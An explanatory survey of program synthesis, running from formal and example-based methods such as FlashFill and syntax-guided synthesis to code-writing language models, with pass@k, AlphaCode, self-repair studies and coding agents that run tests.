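# Program synthesis and skill acquisition by AI systems that write and deploy code

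## What program synthesis is

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a given specification. The specification may be a logical formula, a few worked examples, a set of tests or a sentence in ordinary English. The result may be a one-line spreadsheet formula or an application with thousands of files. The idea goes back to mathematical logic in the 1950s. For most of its history, the field produced short programs in narrow domains. It first reached a mass audience in 2013 through a spreadsheet feature, and then from 2021 through language models that write code.

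*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) defines the task as finding programs that satisfy the user's intent, which the user expresses as constraints of some kind. That definition could also cover compilers, which translate code from one language to another, and machine learning, which finds a function to fit a set of data. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) distinguishes synthesis from both. A compiler applies fixed translation rules on a fixed schedule, whereas a synthesizer searches for a way to do the task. Machine learning usually looks within one tightly prescribed class of functions, such as linear classifiers, whereas synthesis deals with general programs, including those that loop or call themselves. Solar-Lezama admits that the line between compilers and synthesizers is blurry, since some compilers search too.

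Researchers also differ over how much a synthesizer has to guarantee. Fijalkow (2026), in *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models?*, describes the ideal as generating correct, verifiable code directly from its specification. By that standard, a language model that turns a sentence into a plausible script has done only part of the job, because nobody has shown that the script is correct. Researchers who use the term more loosely count generating the script as synthesis and treat checking it, with tests or a proof, as a separate step.

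### The basic terms

A program is a description of how to carry out a computation, written in a notation whose parts have fixed meanings. A Python script that sorts a list is a program, and so is the expression 0.15 × bill, which calculates a tip.

A specification is any description of what the program must do. For a function f that returns the larger of two numbers, it could be a formula (f(x, y) is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them), the example f(3, 8) = 8, or the words "return the larger number". Gulwani and colleagues list other forms, including a program with holes and a slow program whose behavior the new one must match.

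A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language made for one kind of task. Using one limits the programs a synthesizer must search. A DSL for rearranging text might have operations for taking the last word, taking the first letter and joining two pieces of text, but none for drawing charts.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the request "sort the names in this spreadsheet by surname", a model trained on code can continue with a script to do it. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. For example, it might run the script, get an error about an empty cell, and change the script. The harness is the software around the model that gives it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. In this example, the harness would pass the first rows of the spreadsheet to the model and run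 the code it writes.

A verifier is a program or proof checker that determines whether a candidate program is acceptable. For example, a test might compare the script's output with ten rows that a person filled in by hand. A skill is a procedure, stored as code or as instructions with code attached, that an agent can reuse in later tasks. The finished sorting script becomes a skill once the agent saves it with a note on when to use it.

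### Three ways to clean a column

Suppose a charity keeps a spreadsheet of its donors, and an employee wants to change every name from the format "John Smith" to "Smith, J."

The most limited kind of system picks from functions that programmers have already written (trim spaces, split at a space, swap two columns, join with a comma) and fills in the arguments. Each request to run one of these functions is a tool call. The result is quick and predictable if the functions cover the task. But if none of them shortens a first name to an initial, even a system that chooses well will give the employee "Smith, John".

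Another kind of system writes new code for the task, so nobody has to foresee the request. It generates a few lines that take the last word of each cell, add a comma, then add the first letter and a full stop, and runs them on the column. But it doesn't keep the code afterwards, so when a new list of donors arrives next month, it has to write the code again and may well write it slightly differently.

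The remaining kind keeps the new code for later tasks. It saves those lines as a skill and applies them to next month's list, so it can handle more tasks without further training of the model. Mistakes in the saved code also persist, so if it files Gabriel García Márquez under "Márquez, G.", it will do so every month until someone notices. Gulwani and colleagues noted that users of spreadsheet tools can check the output of a small one-off job by eye without seeing the program, but may want to read the program first if they plan to run it many times or on a lot of data.

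These systems overlap. A system that can chain ready-made functions in any order is already writing programs in a very small language. Solar-Lezama similarly describes domain-specific languages as larger languages restricted to a limited set of functions. Real products combine all three approaches. Excel has built-in functions, a feature that infers a text transformation from examples, and macros that users write once and save. A coding agent may well call a ready-made function to open a file, write a script to clean it, and then save the script.

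### Too many programs, and too many that fit

A language with ten instructions has ten programs of length 1, a hundred of length 2 and 100 million of length 8, because each added instruction multiplies the count by ten. A machine that tests a million programs a second can test every program of length 8 in under two minutes, but it would need about three million years for length 20. Practical programming languages offer far more than ten choices at each step. If the language can express any computation and the specification can be arbitrary, program synthesis is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

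Much of this space is repetition. Solar-Lezama gives the example of the sum w·5 + x·2 + y·3 + z·2, which can be written in 120 ways if the grammar allows any order and any bracketing. A grammar that forces the brackets to nest to the right leaves 24. Such restrictions help a great deal in practice, but the space still grows exponentially. Gulwani and colleagues report that in 2017 the best tool for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10<sup>79</sup> programs (by ruling out most of them in bulk), while an expert's implementation of MD5, a common hash function, lay in a space of 10<sup>5943</sup>.

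Those figures apply to systematic search. Language models can now write much longer programs than the tools of 2017 could, because they have learned from human code which continuations are likely and so never consider most possible programs. The number of possible programs is still as large, and a program unlike anything in the training data is still hard to find.

The other difficulty is that a few examples are consistent with many different programs. Suppose the employee gives the system one example, "John Smith" → "Smith, J.". Here are four rules that reproduce it exactly:

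| Rule | "John Smith" | "Mary Ann Jones" |
|---|---|---|
| Last word, comma, first letter, full stop | Smith, J. | Jones, M. |
| Second word, comma, first letter, full stop | Smith, J. | Ann, M. |
| Everything from the sixth character on, comma, first letter, full stop | Smith, J. | Ann Jones, M. |
| Always the text "Smith, J." | Smith, J. | Smith, J. |

According to Gulwani and colleagues, the language behind Excel's feature may contain millions of programs that fit this same example, most of which don't do what the employee wants. A second example, "Mary Ann Jones" → "Jones, M.", eliminates three of the four rules above. But it doesn't show how to format García Márquez, and the employee may not have thought about double surnames until one comes out wrong.

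A richer specification narrows the choice of programs. Solar-Lezama's illustration is the factorial function, which multiplies a number by every smaller whole number down to 1. The example factorial(6) = 720 fits an enormous number of functions, including the one that multiplies its input by 120. If the user also shows the working, 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the intended function is much easier to infer. A complete logical formula removes the ambiguity in principle, but formulas are easy to get wrong. For example, if the specification for the larger of two numbers omits the requirement that the result equal one of them, a program that returns |x| + |y| satisfies what remains. For realistic software, a complete formal description can also be as complicated as the program itself.

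A well-chosen domain-specific language eases both difficulties. Solar-Lezama describes a small language for lists, with sorting, joining, cutting and recursion, and a single example that reverses the numbers 1 to 8. Infinitely many Python programs could fit that example, but in his small language the shortest program that fits correctly reverses any list. However, a task that the language cannot express has no solution in it. Arithmetic, for example, can work out a tip but cannot find the smallest number in a list. The language's designer therefore has to guess what users will want before the search begins.

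### From Church's problem to language models

The idea of program synthesis is older than the term. Solar-Lezama traces it to 1945, when Alan Turing was planning an early computer and expected that the machine itself could do the purely mechanical parts of programming. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church stated the problem mathematically, with electronic circuits in mind. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints in the Synthesis* (2025) restates his problem as finding a procedure with finite memory that turns an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of outputs, so that the two always stand in a specified relation. Designing a lift controller that eventually answers every call is a problem of this type. About a decade later, Büchi and Landweber proved that Church's version is decidable, unlike the general problem. However, for specifications in linear temporal logic, a standard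 notation for statements such as "every call eventually gets an answer", the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

Deductive synthesis, which obtains programs from logical proofs, dates from 1969. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, presented QA3, a theorem prover that wrote simple programs and planned the movements of a simple robot. At the same conference, Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, described a system that turned a specification in formal logic into a LISP program. They claimed that its programs were free of logical errors and needed no debugging. However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so the program will still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. The method also made little progress at the time. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, a research proposal from Green's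 institute, SRI, called the performance of the early work disappointing and attributed this partly to weak theorem provers.

Formal specifications were also a burden, so in the 1970s several researchers turned to learning from examples. Shaw and colleagues worked on learning restricted LISP programs from a single example, and Summers and Biermann worked on learning richer programs from several examples. Pygmalion, a system from the same period, let the user carry out a computation by moving icons on a screen and then recorded the steps. Solar-Lezama considers it heavy on philosophy and weak on the crucial problem of generalising from a demonstration. Tessa Lau and others revived the subject in the mid-1990s with ideas from machine learning. The excitement faded when the methods proved not good enough for practical use, and Lau later published an article on why such systems fail.

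A couple of years after that article, Microsoft added FlashFill, a feature that infers a transformation from examples, to Excel 2013. Solar-Lezama counts it as the first commercial application of program synthesis. Gulwani and colleagues estimated that around a billion people used spreadsheets and that 99% of them were not proficient in programming. On help forums, such users were already posting examples to explain what they wanted, then waiting through several rounds of questions, sometimes over days, for an expert to write the formula. With FlashFill, the user types one result and starts on the next, and Excel fills in the rest of the column.

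OpenAI's Codex, a language model that generated programs from descriptions in plain language, followed in 2021. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) contrasts early systems, which required a complete formal specification and returned provably correct code, with later models that draw on vast collections of existing code and return probable solutions. Codex didn't require a formula or a purpose-built language, so anyone who could describe a task could try it, but it gave no proof that its programs were correct.

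Fijalkow argues that language models have brought fluency and scale, but often without the guarantees that programming-language researchers spent decades working towards, and that the older methods matter more now than before. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches in reactive synthesis, the modern name for Church's problem of 1957. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) claims that large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, outperform the dedicated tools for this problem. The specification is a formula, so a verifier can check any circuit that a model proposes, however the model arrived at it.

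## Searching for a program that fits a specification

The simplest way to find a program is to try every program in the language, shortest first. This works better on small problems than the size of the search space suggests, because most programs give the same outputs as a shorter one on the relevant inputs, and a good search algorithm skips these duplicates.

### Enumeration from the bottom up

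Bottom-up enumeration starts with the smallest expressions in the language, such as the inputs and a few constants, and combines them using every operation the language allows. It then combines the results in the same way to build larger expressions. After each round, the algorithm runs every expression on the example inputs. If two expressions give the same outputs, it keeps only one, even if they would differ on other inputs. Solar-Lezama calls such expressions observationally equivalent.

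Alur's lecture slides *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* give a small example. The language has x, y, 0, 1 and addition, the task is to find an expression larger than both inputs, and the only test input is x = 0, y = 1. On that input, x has the same value as 0 and y has the same value as 1, so the algorithm keeps only x and y. Neither is larger than both inputs, so it tries their sums. The sums x + x, x + y and y + x give 0, 1 and 1, which are the values x and y already have. But y + y gives 2, which is larger than both inputs, so the search stops. The algorithm built four sums instead of sixteen. The saving grows with every round, because each dropped expression would have been part of many larger ones.

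The answer is also wrong, because y + y is 0 when x = 1 and y = 0. Enumeration finds the smallest program that fits the examples, but it does not guarantee that the program is correct on other inputs.

The method only has to run the building blocks, so it can use operations whose source code is unavailable. It can also detect that sorting a list twice is the same as sorting it once, without being given a rule that says so. But the pruning is only safe if an expression's value doesn't depend on the code around it. When x = 3, (x + 2)/5 and x − 2 both equal 1, so the algorithm would drop one of them. If an earlier line of the program adds 5 to x, the same expressions give 2 and 6, and the program may have needed the one that was dropped. Enumeration is also poor at finding constants. Solar-Lezama considers it hard to get beyond a handful of terms even with aggressive pruning, while Alur describes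 the method as fast and robust up to about 20 symbols.

One remedy is to solve parts of the problem separately. Solar-Lezama gives the examples (4, 5) → 4, (12, 14) → 12, (13, 10) → 10 and (5, 1) → 1. The program "take the first number" is right for the first two, and "take the second number" is right for the last two. A short search then finds a test that separates the two cases, whether the first number is smaller than the second, and an if-statement uses it to combine the two programs.

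### How FlashFill stores every answer at once

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the algorithm that became Excel's FlashFill. The algorithm works backwards from the output and stores all the programs that could have produced it.

A program in his language joins pieces of text. A piece can be fixed text, the part of the input between two positions, or the output of a loop that repeats such steps. A position can be specified by a count ("after the fifth character") or by context ("where a space ends and a letter begins"). The program can also test the input and handle different formats differently.

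In the donor list example, the program must turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J." The output has nine characters, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to cut it into consecutive pieces. There are also several ways to produce most pieces. The "J", for example, could be the first character of the input, its first capital letter or a fixed "J". Listing every combination would soon become impractical, but the output contains only 45 different stretches of text. Gulwani's algorithm builds a graph with a node at each position in the output and an edge for each stretch, and it labels every edge with all the expressions that produce that stretch. Any path from the start to the end gives a set of complete programs. The number of edges grows only with the square of the output's length, while the number of programs grows exponentially.

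A second example produces a second graph, and the algorithm keeps only what the two have in common. Adding "Mary Ann Jones" → "Jones, M." removes the fixed "J" from the graph. If the graphs have nothing in common, the examples need different treatment, so the algorithm sorts them into groups and looks for a test that separates the groups. In one of Gulwani's examples, a column of names, "Ken McMillan, II" should become "McMillan, K." and "Dr. Eran Yahav" should become "Yahav, E.". The program takes the word before the comma as the surname if there is a comma, and otherwise the last word.

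Gulwani proved that every program in a graph reproduces its example, and that the graph omits no program in the language except those with certain kinds of loop. But the user needs one program, so the system has to rank them. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes a ranking that favors fewer pieces, text copied from the input over fixed text, and positions defined by context over positions defined by a count. This ranks two of the bad rules for "John Smith" lower, the one that always prints "Smith, J." and the one that starts at the sixth character. It doesn't clearly separate "last word" from "second word". For such cases, the system can run all the surviving programs on the remaining rows and highlight any row where their outputs differ, which here would include Mary Ann Jones.

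Speed was essential for a spreadsheet feature. Gulwani reported that each round took under a tenth of a second on average, and that it took one to four rounds to get the right program. A later extension could also look up values in tables, such as the price of an item. It typically represented about 10<sup>20</sup> programs in a structure averaging 600 symbols, and it needed only one example for 70% of its 50-odd test problems.

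### Counterexamples from a verifier

With FlashFill, a person notices wrong outputs and supplies the next example. If the specification is a formula, a verifier can find the next example instead. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which University of Washington course slides credit to Solar-Lezama and colleagues in 2006, alternates between searching and checking. The search proposes a program that fits the examples so far. The verifier either proves the program correct or returns an input on which it fails, which becomes a new example.

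Alur, Bodik and colleagues gave such problems a common format in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*. A syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS) problem has a background theory T, which fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤; a formula φ, which specifies what the unknown function f must do; and a grammar, which defines the set L of allowed expressions. The task is to find an expression e in L such that φ[f/e], the formula with e in place of f, is true for all inputs.

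For the larger of two whole numbers, the formula is

max(x, y) ≥ x and max(x, y) ≥ y and (max(x, y) = x or max(x, y) = y)

and the grammar allows x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparison and if-then-else. The verifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas of this kind can be true. Alur and colleagues report this run:

| Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's value | Correct value |
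|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

Each candidate is correct on all the counterexamples above it. The constant 1 is the correct maximum for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and x + y is correct on every pair of zeros and ones except (1, 1). The search restarts after each counterexample because a new input can separate expressions that had the same values on the earlier inputs. For example, y and 1 have the same value on (0, 1) but not on (1, 0). The algorithm generated about 200 expressions and stored about 80, but it called the verifier, usually the slowest step, only once for each of the five candidates.

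The final program is correct for every pair of whole numbers, including those nobody tried. This guarantee is much stronger than FlashFill's. It comes from the verifier and the formula, so the search can use any method that produces candidates. The search can still fail. If the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, no expression in it computes the maximum, and a search through an infinite grammar may never stop. Some implementations also check only a bounded range of inputs, so their proofs cover only that range.

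Alur and colleagues compared three ways of generating candidate programs. Enumeration did better than a random walk on all but two of the problems. The random walk makes small edits to an expression and favours edits that satisfy more examples. The third method, which used the SMT solver to find candidates as well as check them, failed to finish 29 of 57 bit-manipulation puzzles within the five-minute limit. The implementations were prototypes, and a more carefully tuned constraint solver did much better. None of the three prototypes could produce a loop-free function to find an element's place in a sorted list of more than four numbers.

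A shared format made competitions possible. *SyGuS-Comp 2016* (2016) describes a new track for programming by examples, with problems on text and bit strings. According to Alur's slides, the collection has over 1,500 problems, including FlashFill tasks, program repair and the protection of encryption circuits against attack.

### Preferring the shorter program

A standard way to choose among programs that fit the same examples is to give each program p a weight that depends on its length |p| in bits:

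w(p) = 2<sup>−|p|</sup> if p reproduces every example, and w(p) = 0 if it does not.

Each extra bit in a program p halves its weight, 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, which is the chance of producing p by tossing a coin for each bit. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives probabilities.

Suppose that in a language for names, each operation takes 4 bits and each character of fixed text takes 8. The rule "last word, comma, space, first letter, full stop" has two operations and three fixed characters, so its length is 32 bits. The rule that always prints "Smith, J." has nine fixed characters, so its length is 72 bits. Both reproduce the example, but the shorter rule, which is the one the employee wanted, has 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) times the weight of the longer one.

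Now suppose some donors have suffixes, as in "Bill Gates, Sr.". The correct rule has to check for a comma and, if there is one, take the word before it. That adds three operations (the if, the check and the new way of finding the surname), or 12 bits. As long as no example has a suffix, the simple rule has 4,096 times the weight of the correct one, even though it turns "Bill Gates, Sr." into "Sr, B.". Adding a hundred more examples without suffixes wouldn't change that ratio, but one example with a suffix would reduce the simple rule's weight to zero.

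The outcome also depends on the language. If it had a built-in operation for "surname without suffix", the correct rule would also take 32 bits and the two would tie. Preferring short programs therefore partly means preferring whatever the language's designer made short. The choice of language matters less with a lot of data, because describing one language in another takes a fixed number of bits, but with two or three examples it can decide the result.

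Enumerating programs from shortest to longest automatically favors shorter ones, and FlashFill's ranking applies a similar preference that was tuned by hand. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) takes this preference unusually far. Its system, CompressARC, treats a set of visual puzzles as data to compress into the shortest possible program and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve.

### Neural networks as guides

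DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues presented in 2017, used a neural network to guide the search for a program. They trained the network on generated programs in a small language for lists of numbers. Given a few input-output examples, the network estimated how likely each operation was to appear in the program. An ordinary search then tried the likely operations first, much as a programmer who sees [3, 1, 2] become [1, 2, 3] will try sorting before multiplication. This made the search roughly ten times faster. But the network made its estimate once, before the search began, so it couldn't take account of what a partial program had already computed.

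Execution-guided search runs each step of a program as soon as it is written and feeds the result to the neural network that predicts the next step. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) reports that PCCoder, an early system of this type from 2018, found programs more than twice as long as its predecessors could and ran about a hundred times faster. Ouellette built a version called GridCoder 2 for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The network reads the starting grids, the target grids and the results so far, then proposes next instructions with a probability for each. The search always extends the partial program with the highest overall probability, and it stops when the results match the targets or after three minutes.

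Ouellette asked whether such a system could combine familiar operations in new ways. He trained it on 14 tasks, such as flipping a grid, shifting it one column to the right or turning its coloured cells green, then tested it on seven tasks that combined the same operations differently. He mainly compared it with test-time training, which further trains a model's weights on the task it is solving (Ouellette calls it test-time fine-tuning). For this comparison, he used a small language model that predicted the output grid directly, without writing a program.

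| System | Success on the seven new tasks |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| Original GridCoder, without execution feedback | 43% |
| GridCoder 2's network, without the search | 10% |
| Test-time training, without pretraining or altered copies of tasks | 10% |
| Test-time training, with both | 90% |

The same network scored 80% with search and 10% without it, which is the cleanest result here because nothing else changed. The comparison with the original GridCoder is less clean because that system also used a different language.

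The two figures for test-time training are harder to interpret. For the 10% run, Ouellette discarded the language model's pretraining. He also removed flipped and rotated copies of the training tasks because they can reveal the answer to a new task. For example, one of the seven new tasks was shifting a grid to the left, and flipping a "shift right" example produces a "shift left" example. He found no evidence that test-time training learns structurally new tasks, and concludes that it mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. His numbers fit that conclusion, but a very small model trained from scratch on 14 tasks is weak evidence about the method in general. In practice, people use test-time training with pretraining, and it beat GridCoder 2 when it had both pretraining and the altered copies.

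GridCoder 2 also found programs shorter than the ones it had learned from. In one case it left out a redundant cropping step that Ouellette had included in the reference program by mistake.

### AlexNot, a search without neural networks

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search. AlexNot favours candidates that compress the puzzle well. This follows minimum description length (MDL), the principle that the best explanation minimises the length of the program plus the length of the data it leaves unexplained. Unlike the weighting above, MDL allows a program to get a few cells wrong if it is short enough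 to make up for them. AlexNot returns several plausible answers with their probabilities, and a person can read every step that led to them.

Case and Danger report that AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition of the puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per task. They also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest.

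Case and Danger reported these figures themselves, and the figures come from different sets of tasks. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, lists NVARC at 24.0% and the third-placed system at 12.6% on the private evaluation in 2025. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's 13.33% as on a par with the top three, but anyone can study the public tasks while designing a system, whereas only the organisers can study the private ones. The increase from 24.0% to 31.53% measures AlexNot's contribution only if NVARC alone scores 24.0% on the same leaderboard tasks. The short running time is the more striking result. The symbolic search takes under five minutes for all 240 hidden tasks, so adding it to almost any other solver would take little computing time.

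### What a hand-made language leaves out

A search can only find programs that its language can express. After the controlled experiment, Ouellette added 11 operations to GridCoder 2's language and six tasks to its training, then tried the system on real puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 training set. At most 18 of the puzzles had a solution in the language, largely because the language had no way to pick out an object in a grid and move it. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of those 18, or 1.5% of the whole set.

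Adding operations to the language usually makes the search slower. Gulwani deliberately left "either this or that" out of FlashFill's text patterns because his algorithm could not have listed the matching patterns efficiently with it. Alur and colleagues posed the same bit-manipulation problems with a grammar of only the necessary instructions and with much larger grammars, and every solver did worse with the larger ones on at least some problems. But Gulwani points out that a richer language sometimes allows a simple program where a poorer one would need a very long one. In library learning, the system chooses some of the operations itself by turning fragments of programs that solved earlier problems into new operations.

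Language models avoid the problem in another way, by writing in general-purpose languages such as Python. They haven't made the older field redundant. In *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming*, Schmid, Verbruggen and Niemann report on a seminar in late 2025 whose participants agreed that learning programs from examples and other incomplete specifications remained unsolved, and that the main difficulty was getting reliable, comprehensible programs. One participant, Emanuel Kitzelmann, showed that ChatGPT 5.1 still struggled to write a function that swaps two elements of a list using only the basic operations for building lists and numbers.

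## Language models that write, run and repair programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. Given the request and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the program ends. Unlike bottom-up enumeration, this process doesn't run any code along the way, so the model can finish a function that crashes on its first line.

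The probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(program) = P(t<sub>1</sub> | request) × P(t<sub>2</sub> | request, t<sub>1</sub>) × P(t<sub>3</sub> | request, t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>) × …

The probability that a language model gives a program plays the same role as the weight 2<sup>−|p|</sup> in a hand-made language. Any probability P corresponds to a length of −log<sub>2</sub> P bits, so a program with a probability of one in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. The model learns each token's length in bits from human code, instead of having a language designer set it, and the length depends on the context. After "for i in range(", programmers very often write "len", so that token might take one or two bits, while a token that nobody writes there might take twenty.

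A correct program that looks unlike human code is therefore very long by this measure. That may be why ChatGPT 5.1 struggled with Kitzelmann's list-swapping task, since few people would write the function using only the most basic operations.

### Codex and pass@k

OpenAI trained the first well-known model of this kind, Codex, on 159 GB of Python code from 54 million public repositories. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives a function's name and a description in words, and a program counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests (7.7 on average). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none.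 Codex did badly on descriptions that chained many operations together.

It did much better with more attempts. Chen and colleagues show one problem that Codex solved only 0.5% of the time. A hundred independent attempts at that problem have a 39% chance of including a correct program. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k samples passes the tests. To estimate it for a problem, generate n samples, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

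pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that 2 of 20 samples are correct and k is 5. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose five samples, and C(18, 5) = 8,568 of those choices contain only wrong programs. So pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>5</sup> gives 0.41, and it is too low on average. A benchmark's score is the mean over its problems.

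The value of that 45% depends on having a verifier, such as a good set of tests, to identify which of the five programs works. Without one, a programmer has to pick at random and will be right 10% of the time, the same as if the model had written only one program.

Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, selecting the one with the highest average token probability raised this to 44.5%, and selecting with the benchmark's own tests raised it to 77.5%. For about a third of the problems, the model had written a correct program but the probability rule selected a wrong one.

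The sampling settings also affect the score. A low "temperature" makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If the only two options have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.2 raises the first to 99.9%. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred nearly identical programs are hardly more likely to include a correct one than a single program is to be correct.

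### Sampling many programs and submitting a few

Contestants in programming contests see only some of the tests, as a few example inputs and outputs. The judges keep the others hidden, and the number of submissions is limited. DeepMind built AlphaCode for this setting in 2022. The system generated up to a million programs per problem, ran them on the published examples and discarded those that failed. It then ran the remaining programs on additional inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted programs from a few of the groups.

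The grouping uses the same idea as the pruning in bottom-up enumeration and avoids wasting submissions on several versions of the same program. Programs in a large group are also likely to be correct, because independent mistakes usually lead to different outputs. However, if most samples are based on the same misreading of the problem, the largest group will be wrong.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that AlphaCode performed at roughly the level of the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces, with no evidence that it copied important parts of earlier solutions. *Programming Is Hard* (2022), a paper on what such tools mean for teaching, reports that it ranked within the top 54% of more than 5,000 participants.

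Reasoning models have since taken over much of this work. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems, o1-ioi and o3, on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. o1-ioi relied on a complicated selection procedure designed by people. For o3, the researchers generated 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, which was enough to pass the gold medal threshold. While solving a problem, o3 sometimes wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of its faster program, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

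Large-scale sampling still helps less capable models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, also reached gold-medal level. It needed thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, a step that grouped them by behavior, and a tournament in which a language model judged them against each other.

### Repairing a program that failed

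A model can also correct a failed program, which is called self-repair. The harness runs the program, then prompts the model with the code and the error message or failing test to write a corrected version. Each repair uses computing time that could have gone to a fresh attempt, so a fair test compares self-repair with extra sampling that uses the same amount of computing time.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved more problems by repairing failed programs than by writing the same number of fresh ones. Repair often helped only a little, and sometimes not at all. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each problem and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 5% higher than with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each failure ten times, its success rate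 was 3% lower than with 22 fresh programs. Starting with a varied set of programs mattered more than repairing each one repeatedly, presumably because a larger set is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

Better feedback also improved repair. Olausson and colleagues had models explain each error before fixing it, then replaced those explanations with ones from stronger models or from people. Code Llama did better with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than with its own, and with them it beat fresh sampling at every budget. In a small study with GPT-4, human explanations raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 could often fix a bug once someone had explained it, so diagnosis was a large part of the difficulty.

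*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models with up to four repairs per problem. Repair raised their scores on HumanEval by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points, mostly in the first two rounds. Models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, but some of its gain may come from tidier formatting, because its first attempts scored low partly due to reasoning text getting mixed up with its code.

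In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested the effect of feedback on language models by giving some of them a placebo instead. He used small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 378 short Python tasks. After a failure, each model got up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions.

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
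|---|---|---|---|
| The original request only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program. Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their old program returned an almost identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for those that started afresh. The harm shrank as the models' first attempts got better, and at 7 billion parameters the differences were within the noise. Showing the smaller models the test output, rather than only telling them that the program had failed, made no measurable difference.

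Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Feedback raised the score of Verma's smallest model by 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, the kind of gain Arimbur reports, but lowered the score compared with the same number of fresh attempts. Arimbur also compared token use and concluded that repair becomes more token-efficient as models improve, and Verma's results also suggest this. Both studies stopped retrying as soon as a program passed the tests used for scoring, so their retry figures depend on a verifier that most programmers don't have.

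In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave full coding agents 200 bugs from real projects and removed all feedback for some agents by forbidding them to run the project's tests. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's later agent also named Codex, this lowered the share of bugs fixed by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed fixes had passed the checks the agents chose to run, so running code often confirmed a wrong answer.

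These bugs come from public projects, so the models may have seen the fixes in training. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues repeated the test with an older model and again found no difference. But that model fixed only 10% of the bugs in either condition, so the result is weak evidence about agents that fix most of them.

### Using test results as a training signal

Developers can also use test results to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning from code execution, the model writes several programs for each training problem, and a sandbox runs them on the tests. Each program gets a reward based on its results, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring programs more likely. This method requires tests for each problem, but no written solution.

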